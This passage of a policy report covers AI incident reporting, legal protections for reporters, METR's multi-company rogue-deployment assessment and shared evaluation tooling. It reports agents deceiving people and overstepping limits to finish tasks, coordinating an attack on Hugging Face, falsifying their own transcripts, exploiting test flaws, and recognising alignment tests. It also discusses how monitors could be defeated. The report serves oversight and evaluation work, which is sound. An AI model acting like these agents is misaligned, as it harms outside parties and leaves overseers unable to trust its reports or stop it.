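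Much of the case for collecting near misses rests on the premise that they have the same causes as harmful incidents. *The Safety Action Feedback and Engagement (SAFE) Loop*, a paper on hospital reporting, states this premise directly. OpenAI's experience fits it, since agents built a message board in May and used another one to coordinate the attack in July. But one case isn't enough to establish how often a warning sign leads to harm.

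AI developers could collect better evidence than airlines have about whether incident reports help, because airlines can't replay the same dangerous flight hundreds of times. Developers could run a shared test on their models, circulate an incident report and repeat the test after each company had made its changes. If the models that received a fix improved more than the others, that would be some evidence that the report had helped.

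### Protecting people and companies that report

A candid report can help a plaintiff or prosecutor, so a company's lawyers will want it to be short. Safe harbors would remove some of this pressure, and GovAI wants governments to test them for AI. In November the White House's task force discussed similar relief for operators of critical infrastructure.

Fear discourages some reports. A review by Health Quality Ontario, a Canadian provincial agency, lists fear of blame and legal penalties among the common barriers that health workers mention. Yet in HHS OIG's 2012 study, staff had not thought most of the unreported events were reportable, and a safe harbor would not have changed that. The administrators who gave these explanations may have understated their staff's fear. Still, it makes sense to define clearly what must be reported before offering companies legal protection for following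 that definition.

The strongest protection would be immunity from victims' lawsuits over the incident itself. None of the three industries' reporting systems offers this, and injured passengers and patients can still sue. Immunity would encourage companies to report, but a developer could skip a cheap precaution, let its agents damage someone's business, and avoid liability by reporting the incident, leaving the victim to bear the loss.

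A more limited approach lets victims sue but keeps the report out of court. Federal law bars plaintiffs from using the NTSB's accident reports in lawsuits for damages, though they can use the investigators' factual findings. US hospitals have a similar privilege for safety analyses they send to approved patient safety organizations, but it doesn't cover the patient's medical record. Moran's bill would likewise stop anyone from using an AI incident report as evidence against the developer that filed it.

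A company could abuse such a rule by putting its most damaging documents in the report and then claiming they are confidential. The law should therefore protect only what the company writes for the report, and existing logs and emails should remain available to a court. Victims would still lose the clearest account of what happened and might not know which logs to ask for. A separate duty to give victims the basic facts would reduce this problem.

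Governments can also reduce penalties for those who report, as the FAA does for pilots. This is an imperfect model for AI because most of the proposed reports would come from companies, not individuals. The FAA's *Voluntary Disclosure Reporting Program* (2009) is a closer match because it covered airlines and manufacturers that disclosed their own apparent violations. These companies took a bigger risk than a pilot does, since they reported directly to their regulator. AviationPros' *Advisory Circular AC 00-58 Self-Disclosure* warns that the FAA could refuse to reduce the penalty and shut a company down if it doubted the company's competence.

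Reduced penalties can shield negligence too, particularly if a company can report the same failure every few months. The FAA's five-year condition limits this for pilots. The FAA also requires that a violation be inadvertent, which excludes the worst conduct but is hard to apply. The law firm Shackelford describes a case in which the NTSB, which hears pilots' appeals, upheld a ruling that a pilot's conduct had been neither deliberate nor inadvertent, so the pilot did not qualify for the waiver.

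AI cases would often be just as unclear. Nobody at OpenAI intended its agents to attack Hugging Face, but staff knowingly let the evaluation continue after an alert. If a company can't predict whether such a decision counts as inadvertent, it may not report the incident. An AI rule should state whether "inadvertent" applies to the decision to continue or to the harm that followed.

Legislators could combine these protections differently depending on the circumstances. A company that promptly and fully reports a near miss could face reduced penalties, and its report could be inadmissible in court. If an incident harmed someone outside the company, the report might still be inadmissible, but the victim should keep the right to sue and regulators should be able to investigate. A company that hid an important fact should lose its protection.

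### How far the comparison with AI holds

Replacing an airport's name with "ZZZ" protects a pilot fairly well because the United States has thousands of airports. Removing an AI company's name would do little to hide it. If an agency published a report about an unnamed developer whose agent had broken into a government health portal, rivals would have only a handful of companies to consider. Removing enough detail to hide the developer could make the report useless. A closed group like INPO may suit AI better, because members can know which company had the incident while the public does not.

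Such a group would be easy to assemble because there are so few developers, but its members might not trust one another. When INPO began, most electric companies served their own territories and lost no customers by helping another plant. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete for the same customers, so one company may gain from another's problems. They also share some of the damage from a serious incident, as Anthropic and OpenAI learned when the European Commission questioned them together. But no law requires them to help pay for one another's accidents, as reactor owners must.

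Lessons from AI incidents may also go out of date faster. A reactor can run for decades, so advice about a faulty valve remains useful for a long time. An AI developer may replace a model within months, and the new model may have different weaknesses. Advice about network access and logs should stay useful longer than advice about a particular model's reasoning.

Causes are also harder to establish. Investigators can often recover a broken part and test it, but an AI model may behave differently each time it runs. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack couldn't run the main model involved. An NTSB for AI would need legal access to models and training data, and staff who could run experiments on them.

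The aviation system also lets individuals report without going through their employer, a feature most AI proposals leave out. A confidential channel run by a neutral body might have given someone on the OpenAI team that saw the message board in May another way to raise the alarm. California's public portal is not neutral in this sense, because the state both runs it and enforces the law.

Finally, pilots follow common flight rules and INPO's reviewers have agreed performance standards, while AI developers mostly write their own safety frameworks. A promise of reduced penalties gives a company that has broken no binding rule little reason to report incidents, and a visiting reviewer has no agreed standard for judging its work. NIST's ten voluntary practices could become the start of such a standard, but they don't yet specify how much monitoring or containment is enough.

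## METR's assessment of four companies

In early 2026 METR examined four competing AI developers, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, over the same few weeks. This was somewhat like the work of INPO's visiting teams, which hold different nuclear plants to one standard. METR published its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* in May 2026. It called the exercise a pilot, and no law required the companies to join.

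### How the exercise worked

METR assessed the risks from the agents that these companies use internally. It focused on one risk, a "rogue deployment", in which a set of agents runs autonomously without human knowledge or permission.

The assessment ran from February 16 to March 16. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw chains of thought. It also supplied non-public information about what those models could do, how it used and monitored AI internally, and how quickly its models were improving. METR wrote a private report for each company. After the companies decided which of their confidential information METR could disclose, METR wrote the public report. The companies saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits in response. The companies had no right to approve the public report, although some of METR's earlier agreements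 had given companies that right.

Outside testers usually examine one model shortly before its release. METR instead assessed whole companies and intended to repeat the assessments periodically, because a company's agents can do damage before the public uses them. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, made the same argument after the Hugging Face attack, in a post quoted in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*.

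### What METR concluded

METR sorted its evidence as a detective might, into means, motive and opportunity. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes the findings.

When METR assessed the agents' means, it found that they could finish software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. They were much weaker at strategic judgment, stealth and anticipating an opponent. METR based these findings on six benchmarks, information from the companies and eight open-ended challenges, including one in which agents tried to hack METR's infrastructure.

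The evidence on motive was mixed. Agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to appear finished. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power.

Agents' opportunity to misbehave depended on the companies' safeguards. The companies' monitors caught many instances of bad behavior but varied in quality, and a skilled opponent could defeat some of them. A METR researcher showed this in a separate exercise inside Anthropic by playing a misbehaving agent. METR thinks a real model would have found it very hard to defeat the monitors, because they could also have read its planning.

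METR concluded that agents plausibly could have started a small rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially harder to stop within months.

The Hugging Face attack, two months later, is fairly consistent with this assessment. Hundreds of agents coordinated without OpenAI's permission, and OpenAI could stop the runs once it decided to. But OpenAI had started the agents itself, so the attack was not a clear case of a rogue deployment. METR's conclusion is also hard to prove wrong because "plausibly" covers a wide range of probabilities.

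### The 44 incidents

Part of the evidence on motive comes from incidents in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 of these in June, leaving out tests designed to provoke misbehavior.

| Where METR found the incidents | Number |
|---|---|
| Its own tests of models that the companies shared | 18 |
| Anthropic's system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks | 21 |
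| An OpenAI blog post | 3 |
| Companies in the exercise, which shared them anonymously | 2 |

METR scored each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and for deception (what it did to avoid detection). Both scales have four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the lowest tier, the agent stays within its task. In higher tiers, it gets around routine security or monitoring, and in the highest, it resists people who are investigating it or trying to shut it down.

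Claude Opus 4.7 then placed each incident within its tier. Seven of the incidents came from that model's own system card, so it was partly grading itself. METR published its scoring rules, prompts and scores, so others can repeat the grading with a different model.

Of the 44 incidents, 25 combined overreach with deception. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so METR judged that routine monitoring could have caught all the incidents if companies had applied it. But in July, agents altered some of their own transcripts during the Hugging Face attack. By October, METR was arguing in its *Updates* that companies should treat the tools that record agents' behavior as critical to security.

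The list can't show how often agents misbehave, because METR chose its own 18 cases as the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it had judged to be cheating. The list also can't be used to rank companies by how badly their agents behave. Almost half the cases come from Anthropic's system cards and none come from public documents by Google or Meta, but that may only mean that Anthropic describes such events in more detail.

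METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or not reported much more severe incidents. Even in an exercise with unusual access, the four companies together contributed only two incidents to the list that were not already public. Evaluators with access to a company's models evidently don't also get its full record of incidents, which is a good reason to have a reporting rule as well as outside evaluation.

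### What one evaluator can learn from several companies

If four evaluators had each reviewed one company, their results would have been hard to combine, because each would probably have chosen its own tests and questions. When models from several companies cheat in similar ways on the same test, given by the same evaluator, the cause is unlikely to be a quirk of one company's test setup.

A common evaluator can also find out whether companies depend on the same safeguard. METR learned that none of the companies' most capable models could reason through many steps without writing them down. The companies also stated that they had not intentionally trained this written reasoning to look legible. Such training could have made it a less accurate record of how the models reasoned. These findings suggest that reading the reasoning was a promising way to monitor agents at all four companies. The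 companies also share a weakness, because a design that let models reason at length without writing could undermine this monitoring at any company that adopted it.

The evidence is also uneven across companies. In the spring, METR had tested monitoring from the inside only at Anthropic. In October it published a similar test at OpenAI, where one METR employee and one Redwood employee found several new weaknesses in three weeks. METR's list of publications includes no such test at Google or Meta, so much less is known publicly about how well their monitors would withstand a determined opponent.

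METR later estimated that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had been growing at 1.9 times their earlier rate, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other developers' models. Someone with only Anthropic's data would not have seen this discrepancy.

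METR cannot freely share with Google what it learns at Anthropic. It sorts information into six levels of confidentiality (METR, 2026). Only the researchers directly involved may know about an unreleased model, and they refer to it by a codename. METR also tried not to invite obvious comparisons between companies in the public report, so a company would have learned little from it about how its monitoring ranked.

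METR's Ajeya Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, sees publication as the best way around this. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) explains that competitors find it very hard to share detailed information privately, for social and legal reasons. They learn about one another's safety work mainly from public documents, which usually lack the practical detail needed to copy a method. Cotra wants outside investigators to publish their conclusions and as much of their evidence as possible. Other companies could then try the methods themselves, and outside scientists could judge whether the evaluator had done its work well.

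### What the companies could withhold

METR acknowledges that a company could leave the pilot at any point before approving the release of its confidential information, and that METR had agreed not to reveal the departure. A company has the most reason to leave when the findings are bad, so these terms could make the industry look safer than it is. Readers cannot tell whether a fifth company started the process and left.

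The companies could also remove or anonymize their non-public information. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that it considered neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It says its need for good relations with the companies influenced such decisions, though it stands by its conclusions.

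The terms of METR's work can vary widely even with one company, as its other work in 2026 shows. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 before its release in September. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's own account of its risks. For *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which followed in November, METR spent eleven weeks studying how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

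| METR's work | Access | Company's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company pilot | Strongest internal models and non-public information | Could withhold its own non-public information but not veto the report |
| Test of Claude Opus 5.5 | The model, for 10 business days | Could review and edit the summary |
| October review | Anthropic's internal risk report only | Could veto or redact; made no redactions |
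| November assessment | About 15 interviews and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

In November, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access of the four companies but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable concern when the subject is how to make AI research faster, but the redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgment. METR had the right to disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence affected, which is an improvement on the pilot.

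METR also disagreed with Anthropic despite the company's control over confidential evidence. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A bigger gap is the companies the pilot did not cover. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, none of which was among METR's four. METR has tested DeepSeek's models without the company's involvement, but those tests do not show how DeepSeek uses and monitors agents internally. The four participants may well be more careful than companies outside the pilot, so METR's conclusions should not be generalized to the whole industry.

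### Time, computing power and staff

The four-company pilot gave METR better access than outside testers usually get. In July some testers told Axios they were getting days instead of weeks to study a model before release. Researchers often shared a single connection that limited how fast they could send requests, and they soon reached their usage caps. METR had ten business days with Opus 5.5, half the time the EU's Code of Practice recommends.

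Usage caps matter most for rare behavior. If an agent attacks an outside system in one of every 200 runs, a tester limited to 100 runs has only a 39 percent chance of seeing an attack, since the chance that none occurs is 0.995^100, or 61 percent. Raising the chance of seeing one to 95 percent would take about 600 runs. If each run is a task that would take a person days, a small allowance of computing power may cover far fewer runs than that.

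Good tests are also expensive to build. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cybersecurity test based on unpublished software flaws. A single flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000, and Canal would be bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.

METR is well funded, with commitments of about $71 million raised in the six months to August. It takes no payment from AI companies and says it cannot accept donations from employees of frontier developers. But it depends on the companies for access and for free use of their models. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that because companies give access voluntarily, "you have to stay on their good side".

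Staff time may be a tighter limit. Bot Mutiny reports that the Anthropic assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people eleven weeks, or about 27 person-weeks. Doing the same at four companies would take about 110 person-weeks. Those assessments would cover only one of the three subjects in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, which also proposes studying each developer's internal incidents and whether its agents could get away with serious harm.

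An evaluator that holds secrets from several competing developers is also an attractive target for thieves. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen an access key for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

METR had tentatively planned to repeat the four-company exercise in late 2026, but by December 5 it had not published a second report. The only later exercise listed in its proposal ran from August to October, the period of its work at Anthropic. METR has therefore learned more about one company, but nobody has updated the comparison since March, which was before the summer's intrusions.

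### Proposals to require outside evaluation

In March 2025, METR suggested that the US government consider requiring external oversight of developers' plans for public safety and national security above a certain scale. Illinois has since required audits, and the FRONTIER Act would add continuous outside verification for the largest developers. Neither requires one evaluator to examine several companies with the same tests.

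Other proposals would give the job to government. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell Says It's Essential for Federal Agencies to Lead Testing* reports Senator Maria Cantwell's view that federal agencies, including the National Laboratories, must lead the testing of frontier models. These laboratories have nuclear and other security expertise that a small nonprofit would struggle to match. After the Hugging Face attack, Fortune (2026) called for a regulator that could compel companies to turn over evidence. Arnold and Llerena, quoted by Common Dreams, want a federal investigative body that could demand documents and testimony while working with outside experts such as METR. Such a body would investigate the most serious incidents after they happened, so it would not replace regular assessments.

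Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed broader legislation in November 2026 in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require frontier developers to assess their risks, accept outside testing and have evaluators inside the company, and it would let the government block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would benefit from rules they had helped write. This would be a serious problem if small companies had to pay for the same evaluations as Anthropic. Lawmakers could limit it by exempting companies below a high threshold of revenue or computing power.

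A legal requirement would stop companies from withdrawing quietly and would cover those that would never volunteer. It wouldn't by itself settle what evaluators may publish, and Anthropic's redactions in November show how much that matters. A law could let companies redact trade secrets from the public report while requiring the evaluator to give the full report to a government body.

Requiring companies to admit evaluators might also make them less cooperative. METR thanked staff at all four companies for their substantial effort on a process that had no established template. A company that is required to take part could do only the minimum, so a law would need to specify the access in some detail, including how long it lasts and how many runs the evaluator can make.

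Cotra is more worried that lawmakers will ask evaluators to verify claims before the science is ready. Companies' safety claims are often too vague to prove or disprove, and nobody has a settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. An auditor who can only confirm that a company followed its own vague policy adds little. For now, requiring companies to admit investigators and let them publish their evidence would be more useful than requiring companies to obtain a certificate.

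Making METR the only approved evaluator would be a mistake, because anything METR overlooked would go unnoticed at every company. Several evaluators could take turns at each company instead, but they would need to run some of the same tests to keep their results comparable.

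## Shared test software and cross-company testing

Evaluators can put the same questions to the same model and still get different scores. In late 2024, government AI safety institutes in the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore gave a set of school math problems to Llama 3.1 405B, a model that Meta lets anyone download. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) reports that the US team's score was 96.4 percent, while Singapore's was initially 89.9 percent. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together, and found that their software differed in how it picked the answer out of the model's text and in how much it let the model write. After they fixed these differences, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 percent.

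Government teams that meet weekly could resolve this in about a month, but rival companies would first have to agree to show each other their code.

### What companies can share

| What a company could share | What others gain | Main reason to withhold it |
|---|---|---|
| Test questions | They can check their own models for the same failure | Future models may learn the answers |
| Simulated environments, such as a fake company network | They can put their agents in the same situation | The environment may reveal attack methods |
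| Scoring rules | Everyone counts the same behavior as a failure | Developers can train models to satisfy the rule |
| Harness | Everyone runs tests in the same way | Few secrets, but someone has to maintain it |
| Logs | They can recheck a score and look for behavior the testers missed | Logs can expose a model's reasoning or private data |
| Computing power | Testers can afford enough runs to see rare behavior | Cost |
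| Access to models | Outsiders can run tests that they keep secret | Theft, misuse and loss of trade secrets |

The harness is the easiest of these to share because it contains neither the questions nor the model. But using a common harness isn't enough to make scores comparable, because each company can still change the settings.

### How a test runs in Inspect

Inspect is a free, open-source harness for testing AI models from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* explains that the institute built Inspect for its own tests and for other evaluators. Inspect works with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Mistral, among others, and with models that run on a tester's own machines. According to AISI's *Inspect*, every test has a dataset of tasks, a "solver" that gets the model to work on each task, and a scorer that grades the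 result.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial* includes a capture-the-flag exercise. Inspect takes a task from the dataset, copies the files it needs into a sandbox and prompts the model to find the hidden flag. The model issues a command, Inspect runs it in the sandbox and returns the output, and the model issues another. This continues until the model submits an answer or the exchange reaches 30 messages. If the answer is wrong, the model can try again, up to a total of three attempts. The scorer then checks whether the answer contains the flag.

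Inspect saves the run in a log, which testers can read. They can also have another model scan the transcripts for problems that the score doesn't show, such as refusals, broken tools or signs that the tested model detected that it was in a test.

A tester could use the same tools for the decoy-server test based on Larkfield, the fictional company whose agent borrowed a university's server. The scorer would have to check the decoy's access records, because an agent that used the decoy might still submit a perfect answer.

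Some tests have answers too varied for software to match against a key, so a model has to grade them. In the tutorial's example, Inspect has the model under test grade its own answers by default, though testers can choose a different grader. If two companies both kept that default, their scores would depend partly on how leniently each model graded itself.

### Why two companies' scores may not be comparable

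Another example in the tutorial asks for the capital of Australia. The prompt tells the model to reply with only the answer, or to ask for a hint if it needs one. Suppose Larkfield and a rival each test their models on 100 questions like this, without hints. Larkfield allows one attempt per question, and its model gets 70 right. The rival's model gets only 60 right on the first attempt, but the rival allows three. Each new attempt corrects half of the remaining mistakes, raising the score to 80 and then 90.

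The rival publishes a score of 90 and Larkfield publishes 70, although Larkfield's model knows more capitals. With three attempts and the same rate of correction, Larkfield's model would have scored about 93.

Changing the prompt or the tools could distort the comparison just as much. If Larkfield left out the instruction to reply with only the answer, its model might output "The capital is Canberra, although many people guess Sydney", and a strict scorer would mark that wrong. If the rival gave its model web search, the model could look up every capital, and the test would no longer measure recall.

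These choices have large effects in real tests too. In the 2024 exercise, the three institutes deliberately used different prompts for a reading test, and the same model scored between 73.3 and 82.7. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites an AISI test of hacking ability in which a tenfold increase in the amount of text the model could process improved performance by up to 59 percent. Performance was still rising at the largest amount AISI tried, so the test did not reach the model's limit.

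The same guidance describes how METR estimated the length of task that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 could complete, measured by the time a person would need. The first estimate was about 13 hours. It fell to about six when reviewers threw out successes the model had achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests. A company that skipped this review could publish a figure about twice as high for the same model.

### What the maintainers of Inspect Evals learned

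Inspect Evals is a collection of ready-made tests for Inspect, contributed largely by volunteers. It had more than 70 tests by July 2025, when Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025) published *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, an account of their first eight months maintaining it.

Researchers found that organizations waste computing power by reproducing results that others already have. They propose a database of trusted logs that records where each result came from. A company could then look up a result, check how the testers got it and spend its budget on something new.

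The original test code often had bugs, and published papers left out settings such as the amount of randomness in the model's answers. Contributors compare the result from each new version of a test with the published one and investigate differences of more than 5 percent, which are fairly common. They also read logs to check whether a model failed because the task was hard or because a tool was broken, since both lower the score.

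Because this checking is expensive, contributors often run only 10 to 20 percent of a test's questions, or spend at most $100, so they may miss rare but important cases. They have to repeat the manual checks whenever someone changes a test. When a company donates a test to a common pool, someone therefore still has to pay for the checking. AISI and the charitable funder Open Philanthropy paid for much of the work on Inspect Evals.

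Abbas and colleagues also explain that testers can measure the gap between two models more precisely when both answer the same questions. Suppose one model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 70. If they answered different questions, the 95 percent confidence interval for the 10-point gap would be about 12 points either way, so the gap could easily be chance. If they answered the same questions, testers can compare the results question by question. With 12 questions that only the first model got right and two that only the second did, the interval shrinks to about 7 points either way, which is good evidence that the first model is better at this kind of question. Testers can't make this comparison when companies publish only their totals, because they can't match up the individual answers.

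### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its internal safety tests on the other's publicly released models. OpenAI (2025) published its results in August. It tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 and compared them with four of its own models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. Both companies relaxed some outer safeguards that would have blocked the tests.

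| What OpenAI tested | Main result |
|---|---|
| Following the operator's instructions when a user pushes against them | Claude slightly ahead of o3 and well ahead of OpenAI's other models |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to get around a model's safeguards | Claude behind o3 and o4-mini, though grading errors explained much of the gap on one test |
| Avoiding invented facts | Claude refused up to 70 percent of questions; o3 and o4-mini refused fewer but invented more |
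| Avoiding scheming, such as deceiving people | o3 and Claude Sonnet 4 did best overall |

The grading errors came from an automatic grader that often marked tactful refusals of harmful requests as failures. It made this mistake with every model, but more often with Claude. OpenAI's staff found the problem by reading many answers themselves. If they had published only the scores, Anthropic's models would have looked noticeably less safe than they were.

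A scoring rule can also penalize good behavior. In one scenario, the operator told the model to speak only in poems, and a simulated user then described a friend having a severe allergic reaction. All the models gave first-aid advice in plain prose instead. The test counted this as a failure to follow instructions, though OpenAI rightly treated it as a success for safety.

The comparison also had a built-in bias. For some tests, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that people had developed to mislead particular OpenAI models, so these tests might have missed weaknesses specific to Claude. OpenAI acknowledged this and warned against drawing sweeping conclusions from the results.

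Anthropic's tests covered sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), whistleblowing, self-preservation and willingness to help with misuse, according to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*. OpenAI wrote that o3 did well on them. It also learned that several models could improve, particularly on sycophancy and cooperation with misuse, but it was already working on most of these problems. The more distinctive benefit was a set of scenarios OpenAI had not prioritized, including some on whistleblowing and "bizarre behavior". VentureBeat's *OpenAI Anthropic cross tests expose jailbreak and misuse risks* quotes Anthropic making a similar point, that no single team can "explore the full space of productive evaluation ideas".

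OpenAI said that more standard test software would make future rounds easier. Anthropic has since released some. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists Petri, an open-source tool from October 2025 in which AI agents create test situations for other models, and Bloom, which generates tests for a chosen behavior. In July 2026 Anthropic published case studies of several developers' models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and falsifying the labels used to monitor AI. A company can evidently learn a lot about its rivals' released models without a formal exchange.

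No other such exchange is publicly known, though the two companies came close. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported that they had been negotiating another. A Chinese summary of the story, 华尔街见闻's *报道：OpenAI和Anthropic正在洽谈相互进行压力测试*, gives the main terms. The agreement would have been legally binding and given each company access to the other's commercial models but not its unreleased ones. Neither would have kept the other's data. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the deal collapsed after reaching the contract stage.

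Even if the companies had signed, the terms would not have covered unreleased models, such as the OpenAI model responsible for most of the Hugging Face attack. METR had access to unreleased models when it assessed four companies. The promise not to keep data would have protected trade secrets, but it could also have made old results hard to recheck if someone later found a grading error.

### Three proposals for common measurement

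OpenAI's guidance of May 2026 would standardize what evaluators report but let them choose their own tests. It distinguishes three purposes for testing, each needing a different setup. To find the most a model can do, evaluators should use the best harness and budget a capable user would have. To compare models, they should keep the tasks, scoring and budget the same and use either one harness or a fixed set of them. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest attack a realistic opponent could carry out.

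Reports should then give the purpose, the tools, the number of attempts, the cost and the checks for cheating or leaked answers. Most evaluators could do this immediately, and it would have exposed the difference between Larkfield's one attempt and its rival's three. But the guidance is voluntary, and it explicitly leaves open how outsiders should test for misalignment, meaning what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. OpenAI published it at about the time one of its own teams saw agents using the internet without permission, a kind of behavior the guidance doesn't cover.

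A more ambitious proposal, also from 2026, is to build public infrastructure for testing how models behave. Researchers would publish simulated situations, grading rules and full transcripts as separate parts that others could reuse. For example, a psychiatrist could improve a simulated conversation with a distressed user, and someone else could apply a new grading rule to old transcripts. Anyone could challenge a misleading test or spot behavior that its creators had missed. This would have helped with OpenAI's faulty grader, because outsiders could have read the answers and corrected the scores. However, outsiders could test only the models they had access to, and publishing everything would make it easier for future models to learn the tests.

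The oldest proposal was for a new institution. In *An International Consortium for Evaluations of Societal-Scale Risks from Advanced AI*, Gruetzemacher, Chan and colleagues (2023) argued that evaluators were likely to duplicate one another's work and that developers could choose the most lenient one. Under one version of their plan, a consortium would accredit evaluators and decide which of them tested each frontier model, possibly at fixed prices. It would also set reporting standards and quickly tell evaluators and developers about any dangerous new ability. Gruetzemacher and colleagues did not settle who would pay for the consortium, but suggested developer fees, government money or a mixture.

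Three years later, governments have set up testing institutes, but no international body assigns evaluators to frontier models, and developers still largely choose who tests their models. The proposal was probably too ambitious for its time because it depended on competing companies and countries accepting one organization's decisions.

OpenAI's reporting list would be the easiest place to start. Public infrastructure suits tests that are safe to publish and models that anyone can use. Testing with secret questions or on unreleased models requires a trusted institution, but a national institute such as AISI could do much of this work without an international consortium.

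### Whether the law requires companies to share tools

The main laws and bills on frontier AI, including the California, New York and Illinois laws, the EU AI Act and the two US House bills, don't require developers to share their tests or test software with each other. They deal with what developers find and how they manage it. Illinois will require audits, but auditors won't have to share a company's tests with its competitors.

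The EU comes closest to requiring shared test software. The AI Act has a rule on standardized tools and the Code of Practice mentions shared infrastructure, but a provider can comply with both and still keep every test it wrote itself.

The law could reasonably leave out most tools, because a company that had to give every test to its rivals might build fewer of them, and a statute could require software that soon goes out of date. The case for sharing is stronger after a serious incident. A regulator could require the developer to give a government tester whatever it used to reproduce the failure. The tester could remove sensitive details and run the test on other companies' models, and those companies would learn more from the results than from a written warning.

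### Leaked questions and models that recognize tests

Once testers publish a question, it may end up in the training data of later models. An agent that can browse the web may also find the answer during the test. OpenAI advises evaluators to prefer private or newly written tasks, and to check whether a model can recite details of a task before solving it. But Abbas and colleagues found that researchers restrict access to private questions in different ways, which made it difficult to get results on them. Abbas and colleagues want one trusted system for holding such questions.

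A partial solution is to publish the harness and some of the questions and have a neutral organization keep the rest private. If a model got 90 percent on the public questions and 65 percent on equally difficult private ones, testers would have good reason to suspect that its training data included the public ones. The private questions would still need replacing from time to time, because a developer that runs a model on its own servers can see what evaluators ask it.

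A developer can also make a test useless without cheating. Suppose Larkfield trains its agents until they stop using the decoy server. The agents may have learned to respect other people's computers, or only to avoid servers that look like decoys. To find out which, testers can vary the situation, for instance by leaving a stranger's cloud storage unlocked. Companies should keep writing their own tests, because pooling their searches saves less time if they all run the same tests.

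Models that recognize a test pose a harder problem. In an experiment described by OpenAI, the evaluator Apollo Research gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores might lead OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered nearly every question correctly, but in 52 percent of these cases its written reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in the control cases. The correct answers are reassuring, but a model that can tell when it is being tested might behave differently outside tests.

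A common harness could make this worse if models learn to recognize its typical prompts and file layouts. Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. Anthropic revised Petri in January 2026 to make its scenarios harder to identify as tests, and has studied whether giving the tool resources from real deployments helps. A model may recognize a test without mentioning it, so testers also need evidence from real use, including incident reports.

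### Shared errors and dangerous tests

Companies that use the same software can share its mistakes. Abbas and colleagues warn that a central collection could spread errors through the field and lead everyone to overlook the same abilities. Inspect, like any large program, needs constant repair. The UK AI Security Institute's list of fixes includes one for a function that omitted some tasks when reading a log, and another that stops agents' commands from bypassing transcript recording. The second is especially important because agents in the Hugging Face attack falsified commands in some of their own transcripts.

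Shared software also has an advantage here because one repair can reach every user. Five companies with their own harnesses might each have to find a similar flaw separately. But a repair doesn't correct scores already published. Companies need to record which version they used, keep the logs and rerun or rescore the affected tests. METR did something similar when it moved its task-length measurements to Inspect. It announced the change and retested models.

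Evaluators should also repeat a sample of important tests with software that someone else wrote. The institutes in the 2024 exercise used two platforms, Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot. If two programs give different results on the same test, testers know to investigate it, although the difference doesn't show which program is wrong.

Some tests are too dangerous to publish, such as those that contain unknown software flaws or detailed questions about biological weapons. AISI often uses safer substitute tasks. Experts have to check these, because a model that fails the substitute might still be able to help with the real task. Alternatively, a vetted evaluator can keep the questions, and each company can give it access to the model. The evaluator then has to protect both the questions and the access, so only organizations with good security can fill this role.

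### Fair comparisons between different systems

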